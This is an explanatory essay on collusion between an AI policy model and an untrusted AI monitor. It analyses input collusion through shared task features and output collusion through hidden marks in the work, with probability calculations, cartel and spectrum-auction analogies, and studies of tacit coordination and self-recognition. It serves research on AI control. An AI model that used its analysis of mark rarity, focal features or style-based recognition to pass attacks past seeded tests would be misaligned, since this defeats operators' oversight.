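# Input collusion and output collusion when one AI model monitors another

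## How one AI model checks another, and where a covert signal can sit

Companies that give large amounts of work to an AI model often have a second model read that work before it takes effect. The model that does the task is called the *policy*, a machine-learning term for a system that chooses actions. The *monitor* is the model that reads the task and the work, then passes or flags the work. When the monitor might itself be misaligned, meaning it might pursue aims its operator would reject, the arrangement is called *untrusted monitoring*. The untrusted monitor is often another copy of the policy.

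One risk is that the monitor and the policy, the model it checks, work together. An *attack* is a harmful piece of work that the policy submits on purpose, and *collusion* means that the monitor knowingly passes attacks it could have flagged. In *input collusion*, the policy attacks only on tasks with a certain feature, and the monitor passes attacks on those tasks. In *output collusion*, the policy plants a mark in its attack, and the monitor passes work that carries the mark. Input collusion adds nothing to the work because the signal is a feature of the task, which was there before the policy started.

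### Why use a monitor that nobody trusts?

An operator could have people read the work, or use a weaker model that the operator has good reason to trust. Both options seem safer, but people are slow and the work may be too complex for the weaker model.

Pressure on human reviewers is already visible in software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that had set out to double its output with AI tools. Pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reads before they are merged) grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews also got thinner, with the share of changes that received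 a written comment falling from about 39% to about 21%. Reverts did not become more common, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though reverts are a coarse measure that misses many defects.

Harder work takes far longer to check. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems step by step, an average of more than two and a half hours per solution. Olympiad proofs are an extreme case, but checking for an attack that a capable model has prepared carefully may be more like checking a subtly wrong proof than reviewing a routine code change.

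Evidence on the weaker trusted model comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which fifteen language models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. On mathematics, one verifier (Qwen2.5-72B) rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. This seems to be because weak models contradict themselves in ways a reader can spot, whereas strong models make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. Pandit and colleagues saw a related failure, in which the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

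*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses Elo, the chess rating scale, to estimate how often weaker AI systems would successfully oversee stronger ones at a gap of 400 points. In chess, the stronger player would expect to take about ten points out of eleven at that gap. The estimates run from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games, with 10.0% for the game about backdoored code. All of these models are old by now, and most of the errors in the mathematics studies were unintentional, so the exact rates should not carry much weight. The more important finding is that the reader catches less as the writer gets further ahead in capability.

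A copy of the policy can follow the work about as well as the policy can, and it reads at machine speed. Something close to this arrangement already exists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it merges. Anthropic estimates that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher on the company's model Astra, who says staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first. Neither example suggests that the reviewing model is misaligned, but both show why an operator might end up relying on a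 monitor whose loyalty it cannot establish.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose an operator gives the policy 100,000 tasks a year. This is realistic because the company that He and colleagues studied produced 196,212 pull requests in 28 months, or about 84,000 a year. Each task goes through the same steps.

1. The operator hands the policy a task, *x*.
2. The policy either attacks or does the job honestly. Write *a* = 1 for an attack and *a* = 0 otherwise. It then submits a piece of work, *y*.
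3. The monitor reads *x* and *y* and returns a verdict, *m*(*x*, *y*), which is either "pass" or "flag". It never sees *a*.
4. Work that passes takes effect, and in most cases no person ever reads it. Flagged work stops and goes to a human reviewer, who releases it if it turns out to be harmless. If it turns out to be an attack, the operator has caught the policy, and can withdraw it and go back over its earlier work.

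(The notation for the verdict follows a common pattern. Zhou and colleagues write *V*(*x*, *r*) for a verifier's judgment of a response *r* to a problem *x*.)

The monitor can flag only as much work as people have time to review. A monitor that flagged everything would let no harmful work through, but it would be useless because the operator would still have to read all 100,000 pieces of work. So some harmful work will get through. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful work that the monitor passes. In this example, an honest monitor has a miss rate of 5%.

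If an honest monitor misses 5% of attacks and its misses are independent, a policy's first two attacks both get through with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or one time in 400. The policy is therefore very unlikely to get a long run of attacks past the monitor without the monitor's help.

Independence is an optimistic assumption, especially when the monitor is a copy of the policy, because two copies tend to overlook the same things. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images by having each model under test judge wrong answers from six models, without being told which model had written each one. A model had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when that answer was its own, even after adjusting for differences in how readily models accept answers and how easy the errors are to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that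 a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss many of the errors its own generator tends to make, so an operator has to measure the miss rate on the generator's own errors. The 5% in the example should therefore be read as the miss rate on the kind of harmful work this policy produces.

A monitor colludes when it detects the harm in an attack and passes the attack anyway, not when it misses the harm because of a blind spot. The verdict on any single piece of work is the same in both cases, which is a large part of what makes collusion hard to prove.

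### The colluding monitor's problem

If a monitor tries to help the policy by passing everything, the operator can catch it by slipping in a few *seeded tests*, which are harmful pieces of work whose correct verdicts the operator already knows. An honest monitor in the example would pass three seeded tests in a row about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05 cubed, again assuming independent misses), while a monitor that passes everything would do so every time.

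So the colluding monitor has to flag the seeded tests and pass the real attacks. This is difficult because both are harmful, so the monitor cannot tell them apart by recognising harm. It needs further information, which might identify a particular piece of work as a real attack, or might only indicate when to be lenient, so that its leniency falls where attacks are common and tests are rare.

Suppose the operator runs each check in a fresh session, with no private channel between the models and no memory of earlier checks. The monitor can then draw only on its training, *x* and *y*. It may have learned in training what signal to look for, but it can find out only from *x* and *y* whether to collude in this check.

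### Where the signal sits

The policy's behaviour on a task breaks into two parts, its choice of whether to attack and its choice of what to write:

P(*a*, *y* | *x*) = P(*a* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *a*)

This factorization is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any policy. Its two factors are the two places where a signal can sit. Input collusion sits in P(*a* | *x*), which describes how the decision to attack depends on the task. Output collusion sits in P(*y* | *x*, *a*), which describes how the work depends on that decision once the task is fixed.

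Identifying a mark in output collusion requires comparing an attack with other work that is just as harmful, such as a seeded test on the same task. The policy's work always depends on whether it is attacking, since an attack does harm and honest work usually does not. An honest monitor looks for that difference, so the difference cannot count as a mark.

To make the comparison, look only at the harmful work that reaches the monitor. Some of it is attacks (*a* = 1). The rest is seeded tests, which the policy did not choose to submit, and honest blunders (*a* = 0 for both). Bayes' rule gives the odds that the piece in front of the monitor is an attack:

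P(*a*=1 | *x*, *y*) / P(*a*=0 | *x*, *y*) = [P(*a*=1 | *x*) / P(*a*=0 | *x*)] × [P(*y* | *x*, *a*=1) / P(*y* | *x*, *a*=0)]

A colluding monitor needs to estimate the left-hand side to decide whether to pass the work. If the value is high, passing the work probably helps the policy. If it is low, the work is probably a test, and the monitor should flag it to protect its reputation.

Pure input collusion works through the ratio that contains only *x*. In the example, the *shared feature*, the property of the task on which the collusion depends, appears on 1% of tasks, or 1,000 a year. The policy attacks only on those tasks and never on the other 99,000. Harmful work on a task without the feature must therefore be a test or a blunder, so the monitor flags it. When the task has the feature, the odds of an attack are much higher, so the monitor passes the work. The attacks themselves can look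 exactly like seeded tests, in which case the ratio that contains *y* equals one and gives the monitor no information. The limitation is that the monitor cannot pick out a seeded test that happens to fall on a task with the feature.

If the policy attacks on all 1,000 of those tasks, a colluding monitor lets them all through. An honest monitor would let through about 50 and flag about 950, although the operator would presumably step in after the first one or two confirmed attacks.

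Under pure output collusion, the ratio that contains only *x* is the same on every task, because the policy attacks without regard to any feature. It can attack on any of the 100,000 tasks, so the 1% plays no role. The odds depend instead on the *mark*, a property that the policy puts into its attacks and that seeded tests rarely or never have. Harmful work is almost certainly an attack if it has the mark and almost certainly not one otherwise. The monitor can therefore tell an attack from a seeded test even when both are responses to the same task, which it cannot do under input collusion.

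Two models can combine input and output collusion if the policy uses a mark only on certain tasks. The formula also covers this case, because the two ratios multiply.

### Agreed beforehand, or reached alone

Wherever the signal sits, the policy and the monitor could have come to share it in either of two ways. They might have agreed on a feature or a mark in an earlier exchange that the operator did not notice or did not understand. Or they might never have communicated, and each would have to work out alone what the other is likely to choose. They could then coordinate by both choosing a *focal point*, an option that people or models choose because they expect others to choose it too.

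Models that agree on a signal must communicate, which may leave the operator a record to find or a channel to close. If each model reaches the signal alone, there is no message to intercept, but the policy has to guess which feature the monitor will look for. If it guesses wrong, or the monitor does not intend to collude, the attack faces the usual 95% chance of being flagged. Copies of one model should guess better than unrelated models, and there is some evidence for this. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites work in which models from the same family more often converged on the same choice when they could not communicate.

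Researchers have reported collusion between AI agents in several settings, including ones where agents review each other's work. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) names the studies in its related-work section. These reports do not show that monitors in real deployments collude covertly.

The study of mutual review by Shi and colleagues comes closest to addressing how collusion starts. Cahyono summarises it and builds on the same set-up. Two agents check each other's work and may accept it only after reading the complete log, but the log never fits through the channel between them. The reward usually favours acceptance. Shi and colleagues found collusion, meaning that both agents accepted anyway, in 94% of runs across ten models. It sometimes began with an explicit agreement in the chat and sometimes with one agent privately relaxing the rule. In Cahyono's follow-up,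 one of three models colluded without ever making an explicit agreement.

Agents can therefore collude without an explicit agreement, at least when they can talk and the reward pushes both of them the same way. This is still quite different from two models arriving at a hidden signal without any contact. It is also much less serious than passing an attack, because these agents were waiving a rule they could not follow, on work that was often perfectly good. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

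## Input collusion: relying on a feature of the task

A policy and a monitor that have never exchanged a message can still act in step, because both of them read the task.

### A public fact that both sides can see

Game theorists have studied this kind of coordination for half a century. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) let players base their choices on facts that have nothing to do with the game. The paper is best known for the *correlated equilibrium*. In the definition published by EPFL, a Swiss university, each player chooses an action according to its own observation of the same public signal. The probability distribution that produces the signals is a correlated equilibrium if no player would want to change its strategy while the others keep to theirs. For example, two drivers at a traffic light don't need to talk, because each sees the light and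 expects the other to obey it, and neither gains by ignoring it.

In input collusion, the policy and the monitor use a shared feature of the task as a signal to coordinate. The policy attacks only when the feature is present, and the monitor lets harmful work through only then.

Whether both models keep to these rules depends on their payoffs. Suppose the policy gains 1 from a successful attack and loses *C* if the operator catches it. On a task with the feature, an attack always succeeds, so the policy gains by attacking. On a task without it, the monitor behaves honestly and misses only 5% of attacks, so an attack is worth 0.05 − 0.95*C*, which is negative once *C* exceeds 1/19. The policy presumably loses far more than that if caught, since the operator can withdraw it, so it has good reason to keep to its rule.

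If successful attacks serve the monitor's goals, it gains by letting them through on tasks with the feature. It loses almost nothing by flagging harmful work on other tasks, because that work is nearly always a test or a mistake. The scheme fails if successful attacks don't serve the monitor's goals, because it then flags whatever harm it detects.

### Bidding by the phase of the moon

People have run a scheme like this. In the 1950s, American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment competed for many contracts by sealed bid, where each firm names a price without seeing the others'. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017), a cartel that included General Electric and Westinghouse used the phase of the moon on the bid date to decide whose turn it was to win. That firm bid low and the others bid slightly higher. Rotating the winner made the firms appear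 to be competing.

The moon suited the purpose because every firm could observe it, it had no connection with electrical equipment, and the firms didn't have to telephone each other before a bid. But they had met to agree on what each phase meant. Five of them held 25 meetings between November 1958 and October 1959. TIME reported that prosecutors accused executives of meeting in hotels under assumed names, and that the firms used secret code numbers in their memos and sent letters to executives' homes.

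The companies came under suspicion because of their bids, not the moon rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public buyer of generating equipment, tipped off the Justice Department after receiving a succession of almost identical bids, as TIME reported when the executives came up for sentencing. An economics text, *Price Fixing*, attributes the identical bids to a price book that the companies used alongside the moon rule. The government still needed insiders to testify, and some of the executives agreed to do so in return for immunity, alarmed by news that four Ohio businessmen had gone to jail in a separate antitrust case in October 1959. Two AI models that settled on a feature without ever communicating would have no meeting to describe to investigators.

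It is less clear how well the cartel worked. Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy* collects Senate testimony that the agreements kept collapsing. One witness said the figures settled at a meeting were "only as good as the distance to the closest telephone". The witnesses had a motive to play down the damage, since customers could sue for three times their losses. TIME reported that the companies began cutting their bids as soon as the government started investigating, which suggests the agreements had kept at least some prices up.

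Still, the temptation to cheat was real. In any single auction, a firm whose turn it was to lose could do better by undercutting the chosen winner. So the moon told every firm what to do, but for a single auction the schedule was not a correlated equilibrium. The firms needed threats to hold it together. Robson (1965), in *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co*, a federal court opinion, records one member's account of those threats. I-T-E Circuit Breaker claimed that General Electric had promised to quote the lowest price to every purchaser unless everyone sold at book prices. I-T-E also claimed that its president told a vice president to forget a proposed 4% allocation of the sealed-bid business. (I-T-E was trying to show that its larger rivals had coerced it, and the judge rejected that defence.)

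If a policy and a monitor share the goal of a successful attack, neither gains by breaking the scheme, so it needs no threats and could be more stable than the cartel was. A shared goal seems more plausible for copies of one model than for unrelated models, though being a copy does not guarantee it.

### Agreeing on a feature without a meeting

Input collusion can fail in more ways when the two models have not agreed on a feature in advance. Both models have to notice the feature and independently choose it from everything else the task contains. The feature also has to occur in tasks where an attack is possible.

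Settling on the same feature looks like the hardest of these. Suppose each model picks a feature at random, independently of the other, and picks feature *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Both pick feature *i* with probability *p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ, so the probability that they agree on some feature is

*A* = Σ *p*ᵢ²

If one feature has a probability of 60% and four others have 10% each, then *A* = 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40.

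The first attack passes whenever the models agree. When they disagree, the monitor treats the attack as an honest monitor would and misses it 5% of the time. The first attack therefore passes with probability 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43.

This is more than eight times the policy's chance against an honest monitor, but the operator still catches the first attack 57% of the time. A single attack is worthwhile only if 0.43 is greater than 0.57*C*, so *C* must be below about 0.75. A policy that gives detection and success equal weight would not try it. If detection is ten times as bad as success is good, the attack must pass with a probability of at least 10/11, which requires *A* to be about 0.90. Each model would then have to pick the same feature about 95% of the time.

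The policy looks better over a longer run of attacks, because if the two models agree on the feature, that agreement holds on every later task. The probability that ten attacks all pass is almost exactly 0.40, whereas against an honest monitor with independent misses it would be about one in ten trillion. If each success is worth 1 and nothing else exposes the attacks, a run of ten has a positive expected value for any *C* up to about 6.7.

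That calculation assumes that both models always recognise the feature. If the feature is vague, they may disagree about whether a task has it. Suppose they have agreed on a feature, but the monitor recognises it on only 90% of the tasks where the policy does. Each attack then passes with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.905, and ten in a row pass with probability 0.37. Since the models have a 40% chance of agreeing on a feature, the overall chance that all ten attacks pass is about 15%. A vague feature is therefore much less useful for a long campaign than for a single attack.

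The sum of squares may also underestimate the colluders' chance of matching, because it assumes that both models choose at random. A policy with access to the probabilities would always choose the 60% feature, which would raise the chance of a match to 0.60. If the monitor also always chose that feature, they would match every time.

Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how people manage this. He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station is no better a meeting place than many others, but people expect other people to think of it. How far input collusion can go without a prior agreement depends partly on whether language models can also coordinate without communicating.

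### How well language models match each other

The most direct evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions for each city, and each asked for a choice from a short list, such as five times of the week or five prizes.

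The questions came in three versions. Under "pick", the player simply chose an option. Under "guess", the player tried to predict what a partner had chosen. Under "coordinate", both players scored only if they chose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 times with the options in each of three random orders.

Aharon and colleagues measured agreement with the *coordination index*, which is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the sample are the same:

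CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

*n* is the number of answers and *m*ⱼ is the number that chose option *j*. The index estimates the same sum of squares from a sample. If 90 answers split in the proportions of the example above, with 54 for one option and 9 for each of four others, the index is (54 × 53 + 4 × 9 × 8) / (90 × 89), or 0.39. This is slightly below 0.40 because the formula excludes pairing an answer with itself.

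Lists differ in length, so the researchers also multiplied the index by the number of options. On this *normalised* index, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5. The example scores just under 2. The table gives average scores for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, when the models had no extra guidance.

| Questions and version | People | Llama | Qwen |
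| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models did about as well as people or better in every row. Nearly all the Nottingham questions that the paper describes in detail have five options. If all 14 do, scores of 2.14 to 2.50 mean that two answers matched 43% to 50% of the time, so the 40% in the worked example is plausible.

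People and models seem to have reached these scores differently, though. People chose almost at random under "pick", and their scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham once they had a reason to match. The models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of their agreement was already present under "pick", which suggests that they matched mainly because they had similar habits. On a question about prizes, the models scored 2.80 under "pick" and 2.71 under "coordinate", so the instruction to coordinate did not help. People went from 1.46 to 4.33 on the same question, mostly by choosing money.

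More reasoning did not help the models either. Aharon and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found no clear improvement, and sometimes the scores got worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a shuffled list. On a question about years, people mostly chose 2000 when they had to guess a partner's answer. When prompted to think about local culture, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often chose 1978 because Nottingham's football club had won the league that year, even though other people were unlikely to choose it.

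This matters for the agreement problem because going from 0.40 to certainty requires each model to reason about the other, and the models in these experiments showed little sign of being able to do so. The result may not hold for more capable models, since the main tests used open-weight models well behind the current frontier.

Closely related models may be able to coordinate through similar habits alone. Aharon and colleagues found that using models from one family improved coordination substantially, because the answers varied less. The size of the effect is unclear. They write that people still outperformed each single family on the Nottingham "guess" and "coordinate" questions, but their averages put Llama ahead of people on both. By contrast, pooling answers from people and GPT-oss-120B under "coordinate" lowered the score relative to people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.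 If unrelated models differ in a similar way, an operator would have some reason to choose an unrelated model as the monitor.

Instructions made a large difference too. On the question about times of the week, the models usually split between two answers. When prompted to think like someone from Nottingham, nearly all of them chose Saturday night. The "coordinate" score reached 4.74, so about 95% of pairs matched. That is above the 90% a policy would need if detection were ten times as bad as success is good. However, both players received the same hint, whereas a policy and a monitor have different jobs and usually different instructions.

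The experiment leaves much of the monitoring problem untested. The models chose from a short list of options, but a task comes with no list of candidate features, so agreeing on a feature is probably harder than these scores suggest. The prompts also described the partner and the reward for matching. No model checked another's work or had anything to hide.

A wrong guess on these questions also carried no penalty beyond the missed points. Aharon and colleagues ran one game with a penalty, the Bargaining Table, in which two players separately assign disks on a board to one player or the other. If they disagree about a disk, both lose 20% of its value. GPT-oss-120B avoided most of these clashes and behaved much like a cooperative player. Model size mattered in this game, with the human side averaging about 32 points against GPT-oss-120B and 19 against the smaller model, but extra reasoning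 again made no real difference. The human moves came from an earlier experiment, so this part of the study does not show how two models would do against each other when mistakes are penalized.

### How many chances the feature leaves

Even two models that agree perfectly can attack only when the feature turns up. In the running example the feature appears on 1% of 100,000 tasks, which leaves 1,000 a year. Many of those will be routine jobs on which an attack could do little damage. If one task in 100 allows serious harm, and those tasks are no more likely than others to have the feature, about 10 chances remain:

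100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

That is roughly one every five weeks. The operator's stream contains about 1,000 tasks that allow serious harm, so the policy gives up 99% of its opportunities so that the monitor will cooperate on the rest. With a 40% chance that the policy and the monitor have settled on the same feature, the policy can expect about four successful attacks a year.

The figure of 10 assumes that the feature and the opportunity are unrelated. If the feature appeared on exactly the dangerous tasks, all 1,000 would be open to attack, and if it appeared only on harmless tasks, none would be. To estimate its exposure, an operator would therefore need to look at its most dangerous tasks separately, because the average over all tasks could overstate or understate the risk.

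Ten chances are plenty if a single attack can do the damage, but they help much less if the attack needs several steps, because the policy does not control when the feature appears. If a plan needs two particular tasks and the feature appears in each independently, both will have it only once in 10,000 cases.

The frequency of the feature also matters. A feature that appears on one task in 10,000 would leave about one serious chance every ten years. One that appears on a tenth of all tasks would leave about 100 a year, but the monitor would have to be lenient on 10,000 tasks. The operator would then have a much better chance of identifying the feature from the monitor's errors.

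## Output collusion: leaving a mark in the work

A policy that finds no usable feature in its tasks, or finds one too rarely, can write its own signal into the work, which the monitor has to read anyway.

### Two prisoners and a warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this situation in the early 1980s as the *prisoners' problem*. Two accomplices are about to go into separate cells and want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry, and the warden allows these as long as he can read everything in them. He suspects a plot and hopes to trick one of the prisoners with a forged or altered message. The prisoners therefore have to hide a second message inside an innocent-looking one and tell each other's messages from the warden's forgeries. Simmons called the hidden route a *subliminal channel*.

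In output collusion, the policy corresponds to the prisoner who writes, the monitor to the prisoner who reads, and the operator to the warden. A seeded test corresponds to the forged message. The policy has far less to communicate than a prisoner planning an escape, because the monitor can already detect that the work is harmful. The only missing information is whether the attack is real, and the policy can confirm that it is by including a mark that seeded tests lack.

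Simmons's prisoners could agree on a code before they were locked up, but a policy and a monitor that have never communicated must each guess which mark the other will use, just as they would have to guess a feature in input collusion.

### What a mark has to do, and what rarity costs

The monitor has to recognise the mark without the operator noticing it. But if a mark is conspicuous enough for the monitor to find reliably, the operator may notice it too, so the colluders need some knowledge that the operator lacks, such as an earlier agreement or a shared habit from training.

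The mark must also be rare in ordinary work and in seeded tests. Suppose 1,000 pieces of harmful work reach the monitor. Ten are attacks, and the other 990 are seeded tests and honest mistakes. The policy marks all ten attacks. If the mark turns up by chance in one piece in 100, about ten of the other 990 will have it too, so a marked piece is an attack only about half the time. If the mark turns up by chance in one piece in 1,000, only about one of the 990 will have it, so a marked piece is an attack about 91% of the time.

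Information theory measures this kind of rarity in bits. If a share *q* of ordinary work has the mark by chance, finding the mark carries

log₂(1/*q*) bits

A property found in half of all work carries one bit of information, and one found in a quarter carries two. For *q* = 1/1,000, the mark carries 9.97 bits. In the example, the odds that a harmful piece is an attack start at 1 to 99. The first 6.6 bits bring those odds to even, and the remaining 3.3 raise them to about 10 to 1. The more tests and blunders outnumber attacks, the rarer the mark has to be.

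Putting those bits into the work uses up some of the policy's freedom to choose how to write it. A policy that left a 10-bit mark to chance would have to write about 1,000 versions of an attack, on average, before one had the mark. A policy that controls its writing can produce the mark directly, but only if the task leaves enough open. If a task has just 16 acceptable answers, all equally likely, a mark can carry at most four bits. In the example, a four-bit mark would appear on about 62 of the 990 tests and blunders, and a marked piece would be a real attack only 14% of the time. A long program therefore has much more room for a mark than a one-word answer.

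The 1-in-1,000 mark will also appear by chance on about 100 pieces of honest work a year. The monitor would pass those anyway, so they don't interfere with the scheme, and they make the mark somewhat less suspicious.

### Any task will do, but the work changes

Input collusion left the policy about 10 chances a year to do serious harm. With output collusion, the policy can mark any task that has enough room, so it could use up to all 1,000 of the tasks that allow serious harm. The difference is even larger for a plan that needs two particular tasks, because the policy can choose to mark both.

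But the policy has to alter its work to leave the mark. A marked attack differs from a seeded test, and the operator may keep a copy of the attack and study it months later. The operator can also change the work before the monitor reads it, which may remove the mark.

### Bids that ended in a market number

A well-documented case of marks comes from a radio spectrum auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held between August 1996 and January 1997. The FCC offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 markets, in blocks D, E and F. Bidding took place in rounds, and every licence stayed open until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

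*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders apparently used the last three digits of their bids to identify a market by its number, which had up to three digits. They bid in whole dollars, often hundreds of thousands or millions, so those digits made almost no difference to the cost.

In their main example, two bidders called USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market 378. By round 59 the price had reached $875,000. McLeod was also the leading bidder in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000, and USWest then bid $313,378 there. McLeod had to raise its earlier bid by $58,000 to retake Waterloo, and it could see from the last three digits of USWest's bid that this was retaliation for competing in Rochester. McLeod bid on Rochester once more. USWest answered with $62,378 in Marshalltown, where McLeod had been leading at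 $56,000, and raised its own bid for Rochester to $1,059,000. McLeod gave up on Rochester, and USWest won the licence.

The last three digits of a bid have 1,000 possible values, so a particular ending would carry about 10 bits if all were equally common, but many bids were round numbers. Nearly half of the possible endings also matched a market's number, so an ending such as 378 meant little by itself. It became suspicious only because the two firms were fighting over market 378 at the time.

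Bidders' ordinary habits made the search harder. One bidder, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011, which Cramton and Schwartz treated as a signature with no hidden meaning. They also ignored 1,551 bids ending in 1, because the bidders were probably just trying to beat a rival by a dollar.

Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search the 23,157 bids for retaliation, meaning a bid that punished a rival for competing somewhere else. It returned 559 candidates from round 40 onward. They checked these by hand, using partly subjective criteria, and ended up with 37 bouts of retaliation, including some coded ones from earlier rounds. Bidders used market numbers in 23 bouts and got the licence they wanted in 12 of them. They also succeeded in 7 of the 14 bouts without market numbers. Both success rates were about half, so the punishment often seems to have been clear enough without the code.

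Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 of the 1,479 licences, covering about 40% of the spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

That gap probably overstates what signalling achieved. One non-signalling firm, Sprint, paid $6.16 per person, and without it the average for non-signalling firms falls to $3.58. On the F block, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same. After adjusting for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz found that the signalling bidders paid less on all three blocks. But on the licences that bidders won directly through signalling, the estimated loss to the government was only $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the threat of retaliation kept prices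 down elsewhere. This is plausible, but the six firms may also have differed from the rest in ways that the data don't capture.

Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on the bidding, call their evidence circumstantial. They say the apparent signals may be coincidental, and they make no claim about what any bidder intended. An operator that found a suspicious pattern in a policy's work would similarly have trouble proving that the pattern was a deliberate signal.

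The market numbers were easy for rivals to read and fairly distinctive in context, but they were not hidden, and the FCC and the Justice Department noticed them during the auction. The FCC later changed the rules so that bidders chose how many fixed increments to add to the current price instead of typing in their own. Bidders could then no longer control the last three digits.

This stopped bidders from signalling through digits, but they could still punish a rival by raising the price of a licence the rival wanted. AT&T had already switched to this method during the auction, using a market number in round 20 and only retaliating without one after that. Standardising the form of a message doesn't stop a sender from signalling through its actions.

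### A mark that nobody planted

NorthCoast's 011 was a habit that anyone reading the bids could learn to recognise. Language models also have habits of style, so a monitor that is a copy of the policy might recognise the policy's style as its own. This is a borderline case of output collusion, because the policy would not have to plant a mark.

The policy's style can serve as a mark that lets the monitor tell an attack from a seeded test, but only if somebody else wrote the test. Tests the policy wrote have the same style as its attacks, and so do its honest mistakes, so the monitor can't use style to tell either of them from an attack.

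Researchers have disagreed about whether models recognise their own writing. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had three models summarise news articles and then asked each one which summaries it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when it compared its own summaries with those of people and two other models. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from a person's. When they saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely claimed any summary as its own. After training on examples from 500 articles, the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, reached more than 90% accuracy.

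A year later, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more negative result. Ten models wrote 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones, and each model was then asked to pick the author from a list of all ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, while random guessing would give 10%. Only four or five of the models ever named themselves as the author. Between 94% and 98% of guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

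*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers ask the question. In tests of up to 21 models, accuracy was higher when a model compared two texts than when it judged one, and it also depended on the subject and on where the text appeared in the conversation. The main complication was that models tend to say they wrote whichever text they rate higher. A strong model therefore seems to recognise itself when the other text comes from a weak model, and can score below chance when the other model is stronger. Some recognition seems to remain after allowing for this. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally capable model, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance in the standard two-text comparison, 17 of them clearly.

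The evidence is weaker for computer code, which matters more to a monitor. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked whether they had written each one. Balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model claims its own code and how often it disclaims code by others, ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When the models compared two solutions, their success depended mostly on whether their own was longer (a correlation of 0.93).

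A monitor would gain little from even the best of those single-solution results. On one benchmark, Grok 4 Fast labeled 89% of its own solutions as its own, but it also labeled 72% of other models' solutions that way. That label therefore raises the odds that the code is its own by a factor of 0.89/0.72, or 1.24. This is about 0.3 bits, far short of the 10 bits in the earlier example. Even if every test came from another model, odds of 1 to 99 would improve only to about 1 to 80.

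The same calculation gives a very different answer for human-written text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model claims to have written its own text with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and human text with a probability near zero. Even if "near zero" means 1%, a "yes" provides more than six bits of evidence. An operator that relied on human-written tests could accidentally give the monitor a usable mark.

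How much freedom a task allows also seems to matter. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) tested whether models could spot machine-written classical Chinese poetry, which follows strict rules of form. Doubao Seed-1.6 caught only 16% of its own poems but 37% of GPT-4.1's.

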